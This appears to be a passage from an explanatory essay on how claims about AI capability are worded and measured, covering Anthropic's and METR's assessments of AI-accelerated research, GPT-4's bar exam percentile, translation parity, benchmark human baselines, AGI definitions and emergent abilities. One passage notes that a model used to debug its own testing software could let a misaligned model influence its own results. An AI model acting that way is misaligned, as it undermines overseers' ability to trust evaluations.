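The change also makes statements about the same model hard to compare. In the system card, Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where its distance from the AI R&D-4 threshold was unclear. In the risk report for the same month, it described the model as "far from being able to fully automate" research in key fields. The first statement was about the work of one entry-level researcher and the second was about everything needed to advance whole fields, so a reader who missed the difference might conclude that Anthropic had become more confident.

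Anthropic's rating for automated research went from "very low" in February to "low" by August, although the body of the February report had also used "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the rating as staying at "low", with less conviction because the best tests had saturated. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August rating, but considers it "plausible" that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

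Later system cards quantified the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the card for Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a card for a Haiku model, from Anthropic's cheaper line, estimated about 1.7 times. Such figures are more informative than a yes-or-no answer about full automation, provided readers know what is speeding up and how the company measured it.

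### METR's assessment and the redactions

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR investigated the acceleration between August and October 2026. METR's team spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff about fifteen times, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

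The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic builds from many benchmark scores. METR estimated that since October 2025 the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analytic choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. In February, Anthropic had written with low confidence that progress had been "relatively steady" over the past year or so. The new estimate supports METR's earlier warning that research could speed up a great deal before AI replaced the researchers.

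Much of the rest of the evidence is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers cannot judge that evidence for themselves, and METR notes that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

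*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed "plausible". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

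Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) accurately reported that Anthropic did not yet believe its work was moving twice as fast, but readers could not know how close the private estimate was to that speed.

### Four phrases that readers confuse

The value of the phrase "no evidence of" depends on how good the search was. Anthropic wrote that it had found no evidence of dangerous, consistently pursued goals in Opus 4.6 after an extensive set of audits, but a company that had never looked could truthfully use the same phrase.

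"Cannot rule out" means that the available evidence does not exclude a possibility, without indicating how likely it is. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it was "no longer comfortable ruling out" the need for stronger protections against biological weapons. Nine months later, it was still significantly uncertain about the actual risk.

"Treated as" describes a decision about safeguards. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stronger protections without establishing that the model needed them. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. This brought in extra safeguards, although OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026 with its programming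 model GPT-5.3-Codex. A report that OpenAI had "found" either system to be highly dangerous would misrepresent a precaution as a test result.

Saying that a model "has reached" a threshold reports a finding, but readers need to know which threshold the speaker means. Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 had "roughly reached the pre-defined thresholds we set" for a straightforward rule-out, meaning the cutoff scores on its tests. It judged that the model had not crossed the capability threshold itself. In November, METR's review called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in a personal post quoted by Mowshowitz. She wrote that the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked as if it "has already been crossed". A headline attributing that view to METR would overstate its published position.

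### Candour or advertisement

Precautionary wording can be a frank admission of uncertainty. Anthropic published the original split of 11, three and two in its staff survey, so outsiders could question the summary of 0 of 16. It also disclosed that it had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software for testing that model, and that this could let a misaligned model influence its own results. Mowshowitz criticises the redactions in METR's assessment but praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all.

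The same wording can also help sell a product. A company that says it cannot rule out its model soon replacing the company's own researchers is telling customers and investors that the model is very powerful, without having to prove it. One way to judge such a statement is by how burdensome the precaution is. Anthropic warned that its new measures against cyber misuse might block some of its customers' legitimate security work. Its precaution on AI research was much less burdensome. Opus 4.6 already had the security that the AI R&D-4 threshold requires, so the main extra step was to write and publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

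The errors and omissions in this case mostly made Anthropic's models look less capable. The company counted a missing survey answer as a "no", and its public report left out the possibility that AI had already doubled the speed of its research. That is hard to explain as advertising, but it doesn't prove candour either. A developer that admits crossing a threshold takes on extra duties, so it has a reason to describe its models as just below that threshold.

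## Human-level, expert-level and AGI

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold uses an entry-level researcher as its point of comparison. Claims that a system is "human-level", "expert-level" or "superhuman" also compare it with people, but they usually omit most of the details. To check such a claim, a reader needs to know which people took the test, what tasks they did, under what conditions, and how their results were combined into a single score. Changing any of these can move the same system from below human performance to above it.

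### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. Half of its 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half come from six essays and two longer exercises based on supplied legal materials.

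*GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68% for the average student, and scored 297 points overall. Pass marks range from 260 to 273, so GPT-4 would have passed in every state that uses the exam.

The percentile had a much weaker basis. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles for it, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Katz and colleagues had mentioned the 90th percentile only in a footnote to their draft, using a chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, objected that most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois was about 264 in February and 282 in July. The table shows Martínez's estimates of GPT-4's percentile in four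 groups.

| Compared with | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th (48th in the abstract) | 69th | 15th |

No chart exists for first-time takers, so Martínez estimated their scores. He took the average to be 287.6, assumed that scores follow a bell curve, and calculated their spread from the pass rate in New York. A standard deviation of about 35 points reproduces his results. The score OpenAI reported, 298, is 10.4 points above the average, or 0.30 standard deviations, which puts it at the 62nd percentile.

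To compare GPT-4 with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark, which left about 69% of first-time takers. About 31% of all first-time takers scored between 270 and GPT-4's 298, so GPT-4 outscored about 45% of those who passed (31 out of 69). The abstract says 48%, but the same method gives that figure for a score of 300, so the 45th percentile is probably correct.

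The 15th percentile on the written half is less certain. Martínez compared GPT-4 with people who scored at least 135 out of 200 on that half, but some candidates pass with weaker essays and a strong multiple-choice score. GPT-4's essays would therefore rank somewhat higher among everyone who passed. Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* made the result look worse by reporting that GPT-4 was in the 15th percentile among first-time takers, when it was in the 42nd.

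Katz and Bommarito stood by the 90th percentile and called it conservative, according to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023). They had discarded GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have set back law students' learning. Neither reason answers the objection about February test-takers. Stricter essay marks lower GPT-4's score without changing who sat the exam, and the July chart that Martínez used also predates the pandemic. OpenAI declined to comment on his findings, Tech Brew (2024) reported.

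Martínez also questioned the essay marks. A law professor and a licensed attorney, both co-authors of the paper, graded the essays together by comparing them with real candidates' answers that Maryland had published as good examples. Official graders use a detailed rubric, mark essays blind, and first practise on 30 essays to make sure they agree. Katz et al. acknowledge that they could not reproduce this process, but they tried to mark conservatively, and colleagues who checked samples gave the same marks or higher. The researchers also gave GPT-4 each essay question one part at a time because this produced more detailed answers.

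These doubts barely affect the claim that GPT-4 passed. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test and got almost the same result, 75.6%. Katz and colleagues recorded 157 points for that half, so GPT-4 needed only 116 out of 200 on the written half to pass in the strictest state. Fewer than one first-time taker in ten scores that low. The pass mark is also fixed, so the claim doesn't depend on who else took the exam.

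The prompt affected GPT-4's percentile about as much as the comparison group did. When Martínez simply asked GPT-4 to answer each multiple-choice question, it got 70.9% right. With detailed instructions and worked examples, it got 79.5%. Among people who passed, the first score would be at the 48th percentile and the second at the 82nd. It is hard to say which comparison is fair, since most human candidates also take preparation courses.

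Human scores may not show people's best work either. The New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive* quotes a comparison with a military fitness test, where someone who needs to run a mile in seven minutes may stop training once they can, even if they could become much faster. Candidates who only need to pass the bar have a similar reason to stop studying, so a model that outscores them has not necessarily exceeded what they could score.

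### "Human parity" in translation

In March 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Unlike most such claims, this one came with a precise definition. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) says that a system has reached parity if people's scores for its translations do not differ significantly from their scores for human translations of the same text. Bilingual crowd workers rated translations one sentence at a time, from 0 to 100, for how accurately they conveyed the meaning. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0, and a set of human translations commissioned by the company averaged 68.5.

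The result depended on which human translations the team compared its system with. Microsoft's system scored significantly higher than two other sets of human translations in the evaluation. One set, which people had made by correcting Google Translate's output, averaged 67.3, and the test's official reference translation, which contained known errors, averaged 62.1. A team that had used only the official reference could have announced that its system was superhuman.

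A result of "no significant difference" also doesn't show that two things are equal. Suppose judges prefer the human translation in 55% of comparisons. A study with 50 comparisons would miss this preference about nine times in ten, and its researchers could then claim parity under Microsoft's definition. Hassan and colleagues collected at least 1,827 ratings per system, so their own study was not small, but the definition makes parity easier to claim with less data. A stricter rule would set a maximum acceptable difference in advance and require evidence that the true difference is smaller.

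In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) retested the same translations a few months later. They suspected that judges who saw only isolated sentences could not see some of the machine's mistakes. They hired eight professional translators, showed them the human and machine versions side by side, and asked which was better. Four judged accuracy with the Chinese text in front of them, and four judged only the quality of the English. Both groups rated single sentences and whole articles.

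| Judgement | Preferred the human version | Share, leaving out ties |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 86 of 189 | 46% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 104 of 178 | 58% |
| English, single sentences | 106 of 172 | 62% |
| English, whole articles | 99 of 143 | 69% |

The professionals had no clear preference when they judged the accuracy of single sentences, which agrees with Microsoft's result, but they preferred the human version when they judged whole articles. One article was about a phone app, which the human translator always called "WeChat Move the Car". The machine translation used "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. Each name was acceptable in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article would think there were three apps. Microsoft's system translated one sentence at a time, so it had no way to keep the name consistent.

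Agreement between the judges was low (0.13 to 0.32, where 1 is perfect). But most of the difference in the accuracy judgements probably comes from context, because professional translators also saw a tie when they judged single sentences. Context can't explain everything, since the other four translators preferred the human English even when they judged single sentences. Microsoft had asked its judges only about meaning. Läubli and colleagues do not accuse Microsoft of a mistake, and Hassan and colleagues had warned that their result might not hold for other languages or kinds of text. The claim was true under its definition, but "human parity" suggested to most readers that the machine could do a translator's job.

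### Studies that compare AI with doctors

*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies that compared AI with expert clinicians at diagnosing disease from medical images. HealthDay (2020) reports that the review found ten randomised trials, of which only two had published results. Of another 81 studies that were not randomised, nine followed patients forward in time instead of using old records, and six tested the AI in a real clinical setting. The median number of experts in the comparison group was four.

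Four doctors give a very rough idea of how well doctors perform. Suppose individual doctors' accuracy varies with a standard deviation of six percentage points. The average of four doctors then has a 95% margin of error of about 9.5 points, so a study could find that an AI "matches doctors" when it is several points better or worse. With 12 doctors, the margin would be about 3.8 points. Even a large group would represent only the kind of doctor the researchers recruited, and specialists and trainees can perform very differently.

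Nagendran and colleagues judged most of the non-randomised studies to be at high risk of bias and asked researchers to temper their conclusions. A study that uses old images leaves out much of a doctor's work, such as talking to the patient and deciding whether to order another scan, though its results may still be correct for those images.

More recent studies have used larger groups of clinicians, at least in cancer care. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a 2025 review of 56 studies, found an average of 12 clinicians per model, with a range of 1 to 109. Another review, *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making*, found that AI generally matched or outperformed clinicians in controlled settings, but it covered only six studies, which varied in how well they had tested the AI on data from other sources.

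### How benchmarks measure people

A benchmark's human baseline often appears as a single line on a chart, with no explanation of its source. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) investigated the baselines for two sets of language tests, SuperGLUE and SQuAD. On SuperGLUE, the best systems of the time outscored the human baseline on six of ten tasks, and the baseline ranked eighth on the leaderboard.

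On almost every SuperGLUE task, the systems answered the whole test while people answered only part of it. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, people answered 100, or 3% of the test. They scored 89.0%, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4%. A score of 89% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points, so the 3.4-point difference could be due to chance.

Some of the benchmarks averaged people's individual scores, while others took a majority vote on each question. If five people each get 80% of questions right and make their mistakes independently, the majority will be right about 94% of the time. A system that scores 90% is then better than the average person but worse than the group, and either 80% or 94% could appear on a chart as "human performance".

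Reported pay also varied, from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may have contributed to poor human scores, though they did not test this. They also found mistakes in the answer keys. One question asked whether it was bad to wash your hair with shower gel. The passage described shower gel as an acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the key listed "true" as the correct answer. A careful reader would lose the point, while a system might get it by picking up irrelevant patterns from the training data.

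According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), Wei and colleagues later found similar problems in a 2025 review of human baselines: groups that were small or recruited for convenience, people and models answering different questions, and missing estimates of uncertainty.

Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks of questions about images, and only 49 included a human baseline. Of those 49, more than half did not give the number of participants, only one mentioned a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution.

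Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and tested 153 people. Some trials showed the image for 80 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move around it, and others let people look for as long as they liked. The question came either before or after the image. In the main online study, people averaged 66.9% accuracy when they saw the image briefly and got the question afterward, and 81.0% when they got the question first and had unlimited time. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people under the harder condition and six beat them under the easier one.

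Even the easier condition did not always show how well people can perform. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%. Kang and colleagues measured at most 60.6%, on a version with two answer choices where guessing would give 50%. Their participants saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in, so some details may have been too small to see. They recommend that the standard condition give people the question first and unlimited time, but warn against treating the result as the limit of human ability.

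### Scales based on the world's population

Replacing a benchmark usually makes its human baseline useless, because nobody has tested people on the new questions. Romero and colleagues propose scales that would carry over from one test to the next. If a share *p* of the world's population could answer questions of a given difficulty, their level would be *L* = −log_B(*p*), where *B* is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that one person in a hundred can answer is at level 2.

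The method has four main steps:

1. Collect questions with known human success rates. Romero and colleagues used two international school assessments, two sets of reasoning tests, and a set of questions designed for testing language models.
2. Have a language model rate how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as attention, comprehension and quantitative reasoning.
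3. Give language models the question, a description of the people who took the test and their success rate, and ask what share of the world's population would answer correctly.
4. Convert that share into a level, and check how well the levels match the ratings from step 2.

The third step is the weakest because nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues checked it indirectly by giving the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking them to predict the result for everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning questions called ICAR, the models' average error was three to four percentage points, compared with about seven points when assuming that everyone would do as well as the subgroup.

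On TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, the average error was 12 to 16 points. The models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.7 with the true results, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results, so by that measure the adjustment made the estimates worse. The same problem would be harder for the world's population, which includes many people unlike anyone in the data. Romero and colleagues also warn that language models have Western biases.

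The fourth step showed that a single base does not suit every ability. The estimated base was about 32 for volume, which reflects how much material a task involves, and about 5 for knowledge. Level 2 would therefore mean about one person in 1,000 for volume and one in 26 for knowledge. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so people found the questions rated difficult about as easy as the rest. That scale would need harder questions to separate ordinary readers from exceptional ones.

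The numbers are not yet reliable enough to establish whether any system is "human-level". But even with rough numbers, the proposal would be an improvement because it gives a separate result for each ability. A system could know more than all but a few people and still be ordinary at something else, which an overall average would hide. "Time horizons" also place systems on a human scale, by measuring how long people take to do the tasks the systems can complete.

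### "PhD-level" and expert win rates

Some labels describe a whole system instead of a test result. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. "PhD-level" could mean that the model answers exam questions as well as people with doctorates, that it knows as much as they do, or that it can carry out original research. A PhD is evidence that a person can do original research in one narrow field, but a model's exam scores are mainly evidence that it can answer exam questions.

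Even the exam comparison depends on which expert baseline is used. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, the AI Index puts human experts at 81.2%, while Romero and colleagues cite a figure of about 70%. A model that scored 75% would beat the experts only by the lower figure. The best models have long since passed both figures, but the choice of baseline still affects claims about when they overtook experts and by how much.

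Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, from early 2025, points out that models of the time could answer PhD-level science questions and still miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A person with a doctorate would hardly ever make that mistake, because people's abilities tend to go together. A doctorate is therefore a good sign that someone can also handle many simpler tasks, but PhD-level answers from a model are a much weaker sign that it can.

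OpenAI's GDPval, published in September 2025, is closer to a test of expert work. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and require finished products such as reports, spreadsheets and presentations. Experienced professionals in the same occupation compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. This method makes clear who the experts are and what they did, which the term "PhD-level" does not.

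The usual summary is the share of comparisons in which the model wins or ties. If a model wins 30% of comparisons, ties 20% and loses 50%, it "matches or beats experts half the time", even though the experts win more often than it does. The result also doesn't show how bad the losses are, since a slightly less polished report and one with a dangerous error each count as one loss. The first version of the test also gave full instructions at the start, whereas professionals often have to find out what a client wants and revise their work after feedback.

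### What counts as AGI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the broadest of these labels. The physicist Mark Gubrud introduced the term in 1997, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Science News reports that it first covered any task a person can do, including physical ones such as making coffee. When robotics fell behind, many people limited it to tasks a person can do at a computer, and later to most of the economically valuable ones. Others define AGI by flexible reasoning on unfamiliar problems.

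OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is more specific than "human-level", but it leaves open how to count work. In an economy with 100 kinds of task, a system might outperform people at 60 that together account for only 40% of wages. It would then outperform people at most work if work is counted by number of tasks, but at less than half if it is counted by wages. The definition also doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, or how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system may need.

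Having "AGI" in a test's name doesn't settle whether the test measures general intelligence. OpenAI's o3 model did far better than earlier systems on ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles, and some researchers called the result a breakthrough. But the computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that "There's nothing about ARC that's general." Whether o3 had matched people also depended partly on how much spending was considered fair, since its computing cost about $30 per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one.

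Comparing AI with people is still useful. Romero and colleagues argue that such comparisons help officials and the public judge which jobs AI could automate and what risks it poses, because everyone has some idea of what people can do. A patient learns far more from "It answers these questions better than most doctors" than from a score on an unfamiliar benchmark.

Refusing every label can also become a way to avoid admitting progress. Scientific American cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argues that people redefine "real intelligence" whenever a machine acquires an ability they had thought only humans had. Chess lost much of its standing as a test of thought after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. For decades the best-known test of machine intelligence was the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell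 which is which. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed it in 2025, and the news got little attention. People may have had good reasons to lose confidence in the test, but anyone who had treated it as the standard should at least acknowledge that a machine has met it.

Flaws in a baseline also matter less as systems move further ahead of people. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, the six models that beat people under the easier viewing condition were ahead of the average participant in all four conditions. Some achievements need no baseline. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had tried for decades to prove, a result that is superhuman whichever comparison group is chosen. It remains uncertain how much else the same system can do, which is what a label such as AGI is supposed to describe.

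The uncertainty has commercial consequences. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and a declaration of AGI would change its rights. Under terms the companies announced on 28 October 2025, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology, and the right to use it first in products, until OpenAI declares it has reached AGI. An independent panel of experts must then verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights through 2032 also cover models developed after AGI, which reduces how much it could lose.

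The panel is a sensible safeguard, since OpenAI could gain from declaring AGI early and Microsoft from delaying the declaration. But the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is so vague that two independent and equally honest panels could reach opposite verdicts about the same system.

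## Emergent abilities: sudden, unpredicted or unintended

Terms such as "human-level" compare a system with people. "Emergent" compares it with smaller systems, or with what its developers expected. People use the word for an ability in at least four senses:

1. Scale-dependent: larger models have the ability and smaller ones lack it.
2. Abrupt: performance stays flat as models grow, then climbs steeply over a narrow range of sizes.
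3. Unpredicted: nobody could have forecast the ability, or the size at which it would appear, from smaller models.
4. Unintended: the developer did not set out to give the model the ability.

An ability can be emergent in one sense and not in another. Suppose a model gradually learns Welsh from web pages that nobody chose for that purpose. The ability is unintended but not sudden, and anyone who knew how much Welsh the pages contained could have predicted it.

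### The 2022 definition

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual technical definition, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper concludes that such an ability cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models, but this does not follow from the definition and needs its own evidence. For example, a short child cannot reach a shelf that a tall child can, but we can work out when the short child will reach it by measuring their height as they grow.

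The best-known example in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" is a set of arithmetic problems from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 benchmarks. The problems involve adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute (the number of operations used to train a model) increased by several orders of magnitude. Performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

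The threshold therefore depends on the model family as well as the task. Wei and colleagues also point to 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the largest GPT-3 and LaMDA models did little better than chance, while a smaller model from Google's PaLM family did clearly better. They suggest that PaLM's training data and design may explain the difference, and warn that smaller models may gain an ability through later research.

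One of their cases is good evidence of an unpredicted ability, because experts who had looked at smaller models misjudged what a larger one could do. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and proposed trying a different design. But PaLM, which kept the same basic design, later succeeded with about eight times as much training compute.

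### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many published jumps in ability come from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring requires all ten to be right, so the model's expected score is *p*¹⁰.

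| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the exact-match score stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test makes the jump look even more sudden. On 100 questions, the model in the top row has about a 91% chance of getting none right, in which case it would seem to lack the ability altogether.

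Schaeffer and colleagues connect this with model size using scaling laws, which describe how a model's average prediction error, called its loss, falls smoothly as the model grows. They take the loss per token to be (*N*/*c*)^α, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a positive constant and α is a negative one. The chance of a correct token is then *p* = exp(−(*N*/*c*)^α), and the chance of getting *L* correct tokens in a row is *p*^*L*. Suppose each tenfold increase in size halves the loss. If *p* starts at 50%, successive increases raise it to 71%, 84% and 92%, while the exact-match score on ten tokens rises from 0.1% to 3%, 18% and 42%.

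The same reasoning works fairly well on real figures. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites scores on three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. For each doubling in size, the score rose by about 6 points over the first step and 19 over the second, which looks like a sudden acceleration. But if a correct answer needs three correct digits, and the model gets each right independently, the chance of getting each digit right is the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. That chance rose by about 19 points per doubling over the first step and 13 over the second, so it did not accelerate. Three models are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and errors in real sums are not independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption of independence is false, but found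 that it reproduced the general pattern.

### The experiments behind the "mirage"

Schaeffer and colleagues had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, which counts the tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct an answer. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size. The researchers also added more test questions and found that even the smallest models did better than chance on exact match.

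Schaeffer and colleagues also looked for jumps across BIG-Bench. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules showed any sign of emergence. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, more than 92% appeared under either exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the model's most likely option is correct. But those two rules would dominate the list anyway if most tasks used them, so rescoring the same tasks under a different rule is better evidence. When they rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA had shown a jump, using the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

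"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes an experiment that created a jump in ability where nobody had reported one. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct photographs suddenly. The experiment shows that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not that scoring rules produced all the published ones.

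The paper also warns that researchers who search through enough combinations of task, scoring rule and model family will find some jumps by chance. It puts the number of combinations in BIG-Bench at about a million. Its own figures (220 tasks, 40 rules and 10 families) multiply to only 88,000, but that is still more than enough for some jumps to appear by chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, but state explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have such abilities. Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) went much further, saying that "We don't need to worry about accidentally stumbling onto artificial general intelligence". It quotes Schaeffer as saying of such a system that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments do not support that much confidence,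 because they showed that past jumps look smooth under a finer measure but did not forecast any ability before it appeared.

### What the objection leaves standing

For some tasks, exact match is the right measure. A phone number with one wrong digit is useless, and so is a program that won't run. On such tasks, a smooth improvement in the model can cause an abrupt change in its usefulness. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best measure may depend on what people want. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that the dispute is about both the mathematical form of a measure and what it shows about mastery of the task.

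That change is predictable if someone has been tracking *p*, but the forecast has to be very precise. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes the job 13% of the time. At 99% it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.5% it finishes 61% of the time. A developer who misjudges the next model's reliability per step by half a percentage point could be wrong about its success rate by more than 20 points.

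Other researchers have found jumps that remain under smoother measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested models at successive stages of training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval, and compared their scores with pretraining loss, the model's average error in predicting its training text. Accuracy, the probability assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score all improved only after the loss had fallen below a certain level. The paper proposes defining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. Because two of the three measures are continuous, the finding responds directly to the mirage argument. It also gives developers a better indicator to track than model size, although knowing that a threshold exists does not tell them where it will be for an untested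 ability.

Luck in training may explain some jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models that differ only in their random seeds, the arbitrary numbers that set a training run's starting conditions. On an addition task, the results fell into two clusters, even when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the model's worst token. If 20% of runs learned a task at one model size and 60% at the next, the average over many runs would rise gradually, but a developer who could afford only one run at each size might well see a jump from failure to success.

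*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and interprets them as a real reorganisation of the model. This is evidence against the view that all jumps come from how models are scored, but breaks in a small model's word statistics are very different from a large model suddenly learning to do something dangerous.

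Another objection is that the abilities are not new. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute them to memory, knowledge of language, and in-context learning, which is a model's use of examples in its prompt. On this view, larger models get better at following examples, and this one improvement shows up on many tests. That would make the improvement easier to explain, but users would still benefit from getting working answers that they couldn't get before.

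By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, since updated) concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a claimed jump persists when the scoring rule, prompt or selection of test items changes, and whether researchers can find a mechanism for it. Few claims have passed all of these checks, so the word "emergent" in a headline does not establish that anything sudden happened inside the model.

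Researchers have also tried to predict jumps. One method that Berti and colleagues list, PASSUNTIL, samples a small model's answers until one is right. A model with a 0.1% success rate would need about 1,000 attempts on average, but the method reveals progress that an ordinary test would record as zero. Another approach predicts the loss from the planned training compute, then the test score from the loss. Both approaches require choosing the task in advance. According to Berti and colleagues, loss can also fail to predict performance on material unlike the training data.

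### The stricter sense from complexity science

Scientists used the word "emergence" long before language models existed, usually without implying surprise. In *Emergence*, McKenzie (2025) takes its defining feature to be novelty, meaning that the whole has a property its parts lack. For example, water is wet even though a single water molecule isn't. McKenzie notes that nobody has established whether unpredictability or sudden change is necessary or sufficient for this.

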